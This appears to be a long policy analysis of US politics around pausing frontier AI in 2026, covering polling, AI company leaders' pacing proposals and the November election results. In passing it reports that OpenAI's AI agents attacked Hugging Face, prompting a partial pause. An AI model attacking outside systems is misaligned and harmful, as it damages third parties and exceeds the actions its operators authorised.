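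Data for Progress described the pause as temporary, the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban, and CNBC asked about a pause that would last until Congress acted. All three are milder than PauseAI's demand for a halt that may never end. PauseAI's supporters can't assume that the 68 percent who liked a temporary pause would accept one that lasted ten years because scientists had not found a way to guarantee safety.

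Common Dreams does not report whether Data for Progress told voters that Bernie Sanders had proposed the bill. If it did, 63 percent support among Republicans is remarkable for a Sanders proposal. If it didn't, that support would probably fall once Republicans learned whose bill it was. They would learn quickly in an election, since the candidate endorsing the bill has a party label and an opponent with money for advertisements.

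**Counterarguments.** AI Policy Institute says it paired most options with the strongest objection to them, which makes its figures harder to dismiss as first reactions. Academic experiments on a pause itself seem to be rare, but CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, ran a similar test on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Respondents saw arguments for and against the treaty. Between 60 and 64 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that a ban would give an advantage to enemies who ignored it. The arguments in favor did better, at 74 to 81 percent, and 74 percent ended up supporting the treaty.

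That is encouraging for pause campaigners, because the strongest argument against a pause is similar. But few Americans would personally use an autonomous weapon, while Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that more than half of voters use an AI tool at least once a week. Some of them might object if a pause delayed better tools. Survey respondents also hear each argument once, in balanced language, while an election campaign can repeat one side's argument for months.

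### Support since 2023

Soon after the open letter of March 2023, pollsters already found considerably more Americans in favor of its six-month pause than against it. In a YouGov survey of 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute that September, 63 percent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligent AI, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. Bryson Gillette's 58 percent in 2026 came from a different question, so it doesn't prove that support fell, but there is no sign of a surge either.

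In Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share of respondents who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose modestly during 2026, from 65 percent in February and March to 68 percent in June and July. Among Republicans, it rose from 53 to 58 percent. Increases of that size could be sampling error, and both surveys came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The importance voters attach to AI has changed more than their support for a pause. In a January survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI was still a low priority but had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. PauseAI and its allies had majority support in principle almost from the beginning, but they have had difficulty getting that majority to care.

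The clearest evidence is a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, which finished on 3 June. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and that a quarter of voters thought so but ranked another issue higher. Only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their top two issues.

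Only about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and made AI a top issue. Those who believed AI will probably kill everyone were hardly more likely to make it a top issue than voters as a whole, at about 7 percent compared with 6 percent. Some may have given a dramatic answer without meaning it, while others may believe it but doubt that any politician can help. Either way, a candidate cannot win these votes merely by persuading people that the danger is real.

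### Top issue for almost nobody, "major factor" for most

Despite months of news coverage, AI ranked near the bottom when pollsters asked voters in autumn for their main concern. In October's New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers as their top issue. Reuters/Ipsos found that 3 percent considered AI the country's most important problem. After the election, Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

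In the NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in choosing a candidate for Congress. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) breaks this down into 23 percent who said crucial and 33 percent who said major. The AP Voter Poll found that about one in four called AI data centers crucial.

Both sets of figures can be accurate because they come from different kinds of question. Voters asked for their top issue can name only one, so AI is counted only if they rank it above the cost of living, immigration and everything else. When a pollster raises an issue and asks how much it mattered, voters can call it a major factor and say the same about five others.

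Voters did this in the NBC poll. Lundry reports that 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran, 73 percent immigration enforcement, and 56 percent AI and data centers. These figures add up to 382 percent, so the average voter called almost four of the five issues crucial or major. The figure for AI and data centers is substantial on its own but the lowest of the five.

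In an experiment the week before the election, fewer voters said that candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote when the question gave them an easy chance to say no. The polling firm TrueDot.ai divided 1,952 registered voters at random into two halves. It asked one half how much those positions influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether the positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that group, 33 percent reported any influence.

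OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably like politicians to think that opposing data centers wins few votes. But TrueDot assigned people to the two wordings at random, so the gap is still good evidence. TrueDot also found that 3 percent named data centers as their most important issue, which ranked the issue 14th on a list of 15.

Journalists and advocates sometimes treat answers to prompted questions as if voters had volunteered them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority had told exit pollsters data centers were "a top issue" for them, though a voter can call something a major factor without ranking it near the top. Harbath reports that 81 percent of voters consider it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, but it would be strange to answer that a president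 should have no plan. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but that preference may not hold when voters oppose the candidate's party or position on abortion.

Questions about a single top issue have the opposite fault and can understate concern about AI. A voter angry about a data center that might raise her electricity bill may well answer "the cost of living". In TrueDot's survey, the leading worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, at 23 percent, followed by harms from AI itself and strain on the power grid, at 15 percent each. Voters also had trouble separating AI from a more general unease. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek panel that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with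 AI" but felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control.

NBC asked about AI and data centers together, and much of the feeling behind the answers was about data centers, so even the 56 percent only partly reflects views on a pause. Opposition to data centers also depends on how close they are. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters evenly split, 40 to 40 percent, on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. A training run isn't associated with any particular town, so candidates who want to turn anger about data centers into votes for a pause have to make people feel as strongly about something much further away.

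### Whether AI changed anyone's vote

An issue changes an election only if some people vote differently because of it, and even asking voters whether an issue is a "crucial factor" doesn't measure that. A committed Democrat may sincerely call data centers crucial but would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

Opposition to local data centers did little to move Republican votes. In the CBS News exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed having a data center built in their community, including 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most opponents backed Democratic candidates, but Republicans voted overwhelmingly for their own party whether they wanted a data center or not.

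NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters in a post-election survey by Hart Research. The survey was publicized by Climate Power, a campaign group that would like candidates to keep campaigning on the subject. The lead is much larger than the two-point edge Democrats had on AI in September, and data centers may be a better issue for them than AI in general. But it only measures which party voters prefer on one issue, not how many switched their votes.

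Voters can want action on AI even if it didn't decide their vote. Cygnal's respondents included AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. In TrueDot's survey, 10 percent chose data centers as a priority for Washington in 2027, three times as many as named them the most important issue in their vote. A new member of Congress who supported strict regulation would therefore have public support, though she could probably ignore the subject without losing many votes.

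### How many votes 0.5 percent is

In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Republican Jon Husted by about five points. If 4 million people voted, roughly the usual number in a recent Ohio midterm, Brown won by about 200,000 votes, while 0.5 percent of voters would be 20,000 people.

If all 20,000 of those voters chose Brown because of AI or data centers and would otherwise have chosen Husted, the issue would account for 40,000 votes of Brown's lead, because each switch takes a vote from Husted and adds one to Brown. That is one point out of five, so Brown would have won comfortably without it. If the same people would otherwise have stayed home, the issue would account for only 20,000 votes.

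A group that makes up 0.5 percent of voters can reverse a result only when the margin is below one point, even if every member switches from the winner to the runner-up. In Pennsylvania's 2024 Senate race, Dave McCormick won by about 15,000 votes out of nearly 7 million. Half a percent of those voters was about 35,000 people. If about 7,500 of them, roughly a fifth, had switched from McCormick to his opponent, his opponent would have won.

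TrueDot's 3 percent figure for data centers would raise the group in Ohio to 120,000, which puts Brown's lead within reach. But five of every six members would have to be voters Husted would otherwise have won. That is hard to believe, because most opponents of data centers voted Democratic and many always do.

The 0.5 percent is a rough estimate. In a poll of 1,000 people, it is five respondents, and a few more or fewer could double it or nearly eliminate it. These voters would also count for more in a primary, where turnout is lower. If 20,000 Ohioans cared enough about AI to vote on it every time, they would be 0.5 percent of the voters in November but 2 percent in a primary with a million voters, where they could overturn a margin of up to four points.

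## How AI companies responded

While campaigners tried to win over voters, many of the people building frontier AI came to accept part of the campaigners' argument. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for tools that could slow the industry down. By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing laws to slow it, though he still opposed a pause.

### What the employees' letter asked for

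*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later passed 1,200. Staff signed it, as did executives including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

The signatories' only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated AI development" is AI research done by AI systems, so the request was mainly about recursive self-improvement. The tools would include rules and institutions as well as technical tools, but the signatories did not list any. One would presumably be a reliable way for outsiders to check whether a company was training a model.

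The letter's signatories argued that society "may need the option to buy time". Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one. They weren't asking companies to slow down yet either, so someone happy with the current pace could sign as insurance. The Future of Life Institute went much further in 2023, when it asked for training to stop at once.

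Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the companies' recent dealings with regulators. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had been forced to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. The government could evidently already delay a release, but a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

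Some employees wanted more than the letter requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." In September some employees, including Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Scholz of Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, but there is little sign that any frontier company did.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki then wrote that no lab had made enough progress on alignment (getting AI to reliably do what people intend) and monitoring to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

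On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier company to let independent evaluators work inside it, and committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what its competitors did. He proposed that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments finally try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

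Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination among companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He was probably thinking of competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Amodei also explained why he wanted a slowdown now when he had seen little sense in one in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, he said, so it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Researchers could now learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it well.

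This answers the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question, "Pause to do what?" It is also awkward for Amodei, because a pause would provide more time to study today's models. If that time is so valuable, his argument against a pause has to rest on the pause's downsides.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed Amodei's essay within hours, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Altman had said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The other executives gave up little by supporting Amodei, since most of his plan depended on governments or on everyone acting together.

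Some critics who wanted regulation distrusted the people now proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race made the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argued that Trump was foolish to reject regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

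### The appeal to the United Nations

Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill the same day (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

The two men's requests were more modest than that warning suggests, and governments could meet all of them without delaying any training runs. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Altman asked for international standards, quick and accurate reports of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them.

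Both men also said their companies would slow down alone if they had to. Altman said OpenAI had done so before, and that he did not believe it was "locked in a race" that prevented it. But two months earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had signed a letter describing intense competitive pressure on every company not to slow down unilaterally. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since they called for pacing. They may have tested those models thoroughly, and pacing as Amodei defined it allows releases, but the timing made the companies easy to criticize.

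### The November proposals

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress in January. This time he proposed legislation. According to Parekh, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would let states pass stricter laws.

Amodei wanted risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside each company, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company used a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. During the wait, the company's researchers would have to keep using older models to develop the successor. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

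Amodei chose a waiting period because it is hard to say which uses of AI in research are dangerous. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently, while a future model might build its successor without any human understanding the process. With a waiting period, officials would not have to classify all the work between those extremes, but they would still have to decide when a new model was "significantly" better than the last.

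The government could also block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Amodei wanted a well-defined procedure for such decisions so that they would not be arbitrary or secret.

Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version of some of these rules. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams can use it. It also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Reuters reported that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems with help from staff freed by the delay. Anthropic was also moving over 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security,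 and had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

These steps are a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. But Amodei described them as experiments, so the company could drop them, and no regulator would check whether a piece of research broke the 14-day rule.

### Why Amodei opposes a pause

Amodei gave three reasons in the November essay for opposing a general pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

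The benefits matter to him personally. In September he wrote that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A pause would delay cures like that one, and a slowdown would also delay them, though by less. PauseAI would exempt narrow medical systems, which would reduce the delay but not eliminate it if the best medical research comes to depend on general models.

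The table compares his proposals with what pause campaigners want.

| Question | Amodei | PauseAI | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do large training runs stop? | No, unless the government blocks a particular one | Yes | Yes |
| What ends the delay? | The wait expires, or the model passes its tests | Developers can guarantee safety and the technology is under democratic control | A new department is staffed and has written clear rules |
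| Who checks? | Government agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | An international agency | The new department |
| Is superintelligence illegal? | No | The halt would prevent it | Yes, permanently |
| What about China? | Coordinate where possible, and keep export controls | Bring it into a treaty | Seek agreements, but start at home without them |

There is more agreement over supervision than the first row suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, favors a pause. But the group's reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), supported the risk assessments, the mandatory tests and the embedded evaluators. Lifland also agreed that the government should be able to block a model, though he expected arguments over each decision because the science of assessing risk is so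 poor. He would therefore rather limit the computing power companies can devote to AI research, which officials could measure without first agreeing on how dangerous a model was.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a large difference. If so, the United States might slow down for long enough and still finish ahead of China. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far more than the US lead over China. If he is right, no slowdown that preserves the lead is long enough, and an agreement with China becomes necessary.

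### How much time the waits would buy

Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Lifland suspected that the two-to-three-day estimate was slightly too low. All of these figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

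In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) supposed that Anthropic was six generations of models away from losing control, and that all progress stopped during a 14-day wait for each generation. The waits would then delay the loss of control by a total of 84 days. He compared Amodei to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when he ought to stop the car.

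On the same assumptions, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, about the extra year or more that Amodei hoped for. Lifland's figures are much lower, probably because researchers would keep working during a wait with the previous model, which might be nearly as useful. A regulator who wanted a full extra year would have to make the wait considerably longer or restrict the other research as well.

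### Whether a company should stop alone

Amodei recommended that all companies wait 60 to 90 days after each model but adopted a 14-day wait for Anthropic. His reason for the difference is roughly his answer to people who want Anthropic to slow down on its own. He says the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and China is seldom more than a year behind them. A company that waited three months after every model while its rivals didn't wait at all could soon fall behind.

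Anthropic went public in November, and Reuters attributed the short 14-day wait partly to pressure from investors. But the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the wait, so it does not seem to have alarmed investors.

Amodei argues that a leading company can do more for safety because competitors copy its practices to attract staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

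In the fall, the blogger Scott Alexander defended safety-minded people who stay in the AI race. His essay *Against SURA* criticized a strategy called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in which people who think their company is endangering the world stop work and warn the public. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments, followed by a pause arranged among the most safety-conscious companies. If both failed, he wanted those companies to still be able to build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer.

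Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, thought Alexander's fallback was much the same as the "openly domineering and jingoistic" case for American AI supremacy, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate so that others can't overtake them. Buterin's objection has force, since every company in a race can justify itself this way, but it doesn't settle whether a careful company should stop if a careless one would carry on.

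In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argued that a company could pause alone and resume if nobody followed. It would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research, and move the affected researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them. Because it was acting alone, the company could define the pause to fit its own teams, and then work with other companies and governments on a stronger definition.

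If competitors ignore such a pause, the company loses some months but not its business. Hassabis and Amodei had both said earlier in the year that they might stop or slow down if others did too. Irving doubts that such conditional promises are easier to get than a pause, because each company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others have done enough. Under his plan, one company pauses first, which gives the others a definite action to respond to.

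Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is a small step in this direction, but it doesn't test Irving's idea, because Anthropic continued other capabilities research and did not make the length of the delay depend on what OpenAI or Google did.

Kokotajlo's group recommends something similar for the United States as a whole. It wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the Americans are serious, while diplomats try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without letting China win. Amodei's warning about authoritarian states therefore applies less to this plan than to a permanent halt, though the United States would still give up part of its lead during the talks.

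### Companies and investors opposed to limits

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the September call. He and Amodei had long differed over China and open-source AI, which developers publish for anyone to use. They also have opposing commercial interests, because Amodei wants tighter export controls on the chips Nvidia sells.

Meta's position is less clear. Zhao and Summer Yue, the company's director of alignment, signed the July letter, but as individuals, and Parekh's list of executives who quickly supported Amodei includes nobody from Meta.

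Amodei's plan would let states set stricter rules than federal law, which would create a patchwork of state rules. The investors behind Leading the Future, the industry super PAC, have been spending to prevent that. OpenAI's leaders were divided. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the super PAC, while Altman and Pachocki were calling for restraint.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules only large companies can afford to follow.

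Alexander had already answered a general version of this charge in October. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander also noted that the executives now warning about AI had given the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Amodei, for instance, was working on AI risk by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic.

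That is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere people can still propose rules that help their own companies. Whether Amodei's rules would help Anthropic depends on the details. Small start-ups would be exempt, which removes the most familiar kind of regulatory capture. A company trying to catch up would become subject to the rules as it neared the frontier, and Anthropic, which already has evaluators inside it, would meet that requirement more easily than a newcomer. But the waiting period would apply when a company has a significantly stronger model, so it would stop the leader from using its best system to get further ahead.

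The charge applies much less well to a pause, because Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from the most advanced models, and a halt to large training runs would give smaller companies time to catch up.

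## The November 2026 election results

Abdul El-Sayed, the best-known candidate to campaign for a pause on frontier AI, won Michigan's Senate race on 3 November 2026 by about seven points. The same day, voters rejected data centers in almost every place that held a vote on them, and the AI industry's largest super PAC lost the one close race it entered. But Democrats won almost everywhere, including in states that rarely elect them, so El-Sayed's victory is weak evidence of support for any single part of his platform, including the pause.

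### The size of the Democratic wave

Democrats took control of both houses of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists seven Senate seats gained from Republicans, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Kansas had last elected a Democratic senator in 1932. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that the party also flipped five governorships. NBC projected that Democrats would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 and 43 more than they won in 2024.

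Prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran gave voters plenty of reasons unrelated to AI to punish Republicans, as Newton noted in *The AI backlash needs a plan* (2026). Republican officials had bet that putting Trump at the center of the campaign would bring out his supporters, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

Michigan also moved strongly toward the Democrats. Mencarini (2026), in *How Abdul El-Sayed, Jocelyn Benson won Michigan*, reports that all 83 counties shifted toward the party compared with 2024, and that more than 4.8 million people voted, apparently a record for a midterm. The state's Democratic House candidates, who together had won slightly fewer votes than the Republicans in 2024, finished about nine points ahead in 2026. Any Democrat running for the Senate there could therefore expect to do much better than the party's candidate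 did in 2024, regardless of their position on AI.

### El-Sayed compared with other Michigan Democrats

El-Sayed beat Mike Rogers by about 341,000 votes. Comparing him with the other Democrats on the same ballot is the obvious way to judge whether his support for a pause helped him. The leads in the table were calculated from unrounded vote shares.

| Contest | Democratic candidate | Democratic share | Republican share | Lead |
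|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Jocelyn Benson | 54.6% | 43.7% | 10.9 points |
| Secretary of state | Garlin Gilchrist | 53.8% | 43.5% | 10.3 points |
| US House | District candidates combined | 53.4% | 44.5% | 8.9 points |
| State Senate | District candidates combined | 54.1% | 45.3% | 8.8 points |
| Attorney general | Eli Savit | 52.5% | 44.7% | 7.8 points |
| US Senate | Abdul El-Sayed | 52.6% | 45.4% | 7.1 points |

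El-Sayed had the smallest lead of the group. He was nearly four points behind Benson but less than one behind Savit, a county prosecutor. The pause does not appear to have been a great asset, since El-Sayed ran ahead of none of these candidates. It probably did not frighten off many voters either, or he would have finished well behind Savit as well as Benson.

El-Sayed received about 93,000 fewer votes than Benson, and Rogers received about 86,000 more than Benson's Republican opponent, John James. If about 90,000 people, only about one voter in fifty, voted for both Benson and Rogers, they account for nearly all of the gap between Benson and El-Sayed.

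Those voters had many possible reasons. Benson had already won two statewide elections as secretary of state, while El-Sayed had never held elected office. James had won his own primary with only 50.1 percent of the vote. El-Sayed was also well to the left of most Democrats who win in Michigan. Mencarini describes him as a progressive who campaigned on universal healthcare and taxing the rich, and he also wanted to put half of the frontier AI industry into public ownership. A moderate who disliked those positions might have voted for Rogers without hearing about the pause.

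A second comparison is with 2024, when Rogers was the Republican candidate for Michigan's other Senate seat and lost to Elissa Slotkin, a moderate Democrat, by 0.3 points. El-Sayed improved on Slotkin's margin by 6.8 points, but Michigan's Democratic House candidates improved theirs by 9.7 points over the same two years. El-Sayed therefore did about three points worse than Slotkin would have done if her margin had grown as much as the House candidates' did.

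Both comparisons suggest that El-Sayed was perhaps two to four points weaker as a candidate than an average Michigan Democrat. They can't isolate the effect of his call for a pause, which may have reduced his vote, made no difference, or won him votes that he lost over something else. A better test would compare his polling with Benson's before and after 9 September, when he first called for a pause. If he fell relative to her in the following weeks, that call would be a plausible cause.

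Michigan's result still showed, for the first time, that a Democrat can support a pause in a swing state and win comfortably in a good year for the party. Candidates would be rash to assume the same in an average year, since Slotkin won in 2024 by only 19,000 votes and a half-point penalty for supporting a pause would have lost her the seat.

### Other candidates who backed a pause

Greg Casar, who sponsored the pause bill with Bernie Sanders, will be in the incoming House majority. His victory is much weaker evidence than El-Sayed's because he represents Austin, one of the most Democratic cities in Texas, where a Democrat with no opinion about AI would also have won. Newton reports that Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" after the election.

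Will Lawrence, who had also called for a pause, ran in Michigan's 7th District. Democrats gained three House seats in Michigan, but even a win in the 7th would be hard to interpret as support for a pause. Lawrence had called for a pause and a data center moratorium together, in a district where many people were already angry about data centers. His supporters could have liked the moratorium and ignored the pause.

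Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, said just after the vote that a pause and a superintelligence ban should top the party's agenda "on day one", according to Krueger.

There are few results to analyze, and only El-Sayed's comes from a prominent, competitive race in which the candidate campaigned on the pause. Researchers can't estimate a policy's electoral effect from one case.

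### Ballot measures on data centers

Voters gave a much clearer answer about data centers, because many of them could vote on the question directly. They decided against the industry on 40 of the 41 data center measures on ballots nationwide. Newton reports that voters approved bans or restrictions in at least 38 jurisdictions.

The Democratic wave can't explain a result like that. People could vote for a Republican congressman and against a data center on the same ballot, and most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed having one in their community. The measures also didn't require anyone to weigh data centers against grocery prices or the war, so they are better evidence of what voters want than any candidate's victory.

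A national referendum would probably be closer than 40 to 1. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents or local officials are already worried about a project, so places that would welcome the jobs and tax revenue are less likely to hold a vote.

The measures also show little about support for a pause. Building a data center elsewhere satisfies a resident who voted against it because of its noise or its effect on her electricity bill, but it doesn't help someone worried about losing control of AI. Newton expects AI companies to respond to bans by moving data centers to other states, other countries or even space.

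The restrictions could still slow AI development if enough places adopt them. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs warned clients to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data center capacity. Politico, however, thought the results were unlikely to halt the spread of data centers but might make them more expensive to build, according to *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026).

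### Candidates who wanted a moratorium

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa centered her campaign for governor on an immediate moratorium on data center construction. She beat the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, whose party, Krueger notes, had held the office for 32 years. But Abbott had by then imposed a temporary moratorium himself, so Texans were choosing between a strict restriction and a milder one.

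The state's Senate race also makes it hard to credit the moratorium with Hinojosa's victory. Democrat James Talarico beat Ken Paxton, a Republican who wanted stricter rules for data centers. In Ohio, Jon Husted lost his Senate seat to Sherrod Brown, who called him "the face of data centers" and attacked the tax breaks he had given them as lieutenant governor. Husted had tried to protect himself late in the campaign by sponsoring a bill to keep consumers from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers require, but it failed to pass.

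Republicans lost after promoting data centers, after restricting them, and after promoting them and then changing course. This would be expected if voters mainly cared about the candidate's party. Data centers may have increased Hinojosa's margin or Brown's, but Democrats also won in Kansas that night, so neither result is unusual enough to require that explanation.

New Hampshire is the best evidence that a moratorium can help a Republican. Governor Kelly Ayotte, whom Krueger describes as a vulnerable incumbent, adopted the call for one in September and won. On the same day, Democrat Chris Pappas kept the state's open Senate seat for his party, so some people must have voted for both. But New Hampshire also reelected a Republican governor, Chris Sununu, in the Democratic wave of 2018, when hardly anyone was campaigning about data centers.

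Ayotte and Abbott held similar positions but had opposite results. Tom Leonard, the Michigan Republican who wanted a one-year moratorium, didn't reach the general election, because James won the nomination. Supporting a moratorium may well save a Republican some votes, but these races don't show how many.

### The super PACs' results

The AI industry's money looked overwhelming when Leading the Future launched with $100 million in commitments, but by the autumn the industry's opponents were outspending it on data centers, the subject it least wanted to discuss. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, according to Newsweek.

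Leading the Future spent only about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Almost half went to Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran ads that portrayed her as Trump's puppet, more interested in his data centers than in her constituents' living expenses. Graham lost the race, which Hashim says was the only competitive one Leading the Future took part in.

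It is unclear whether the industry's support helped Graham, hurt him, or had no effect. It gave Andrews a stronger campaign message, since Graham was one of the largest recipients of AI money in the country. But Republicans also lost Senate seats in Kansas and Maine, and the super PAC presumably chose South Carolina because the race was already close.

The group's restraint may reveal more than its defeat. Stan reports that it finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank, even though its allies were losing across the country. In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Perhaps the group had come to agree, or perhaps it saw that a few million dollars could not stop an electoral wave. Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars and, by Newton's account, also got almost nothing for it.

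Public First, the network that favors stronger safeguards, spent over $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won. Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million by July, which brings the two groups' combined spending above the $79 million count, so Public First's total probably includes spending that the count leaves out. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

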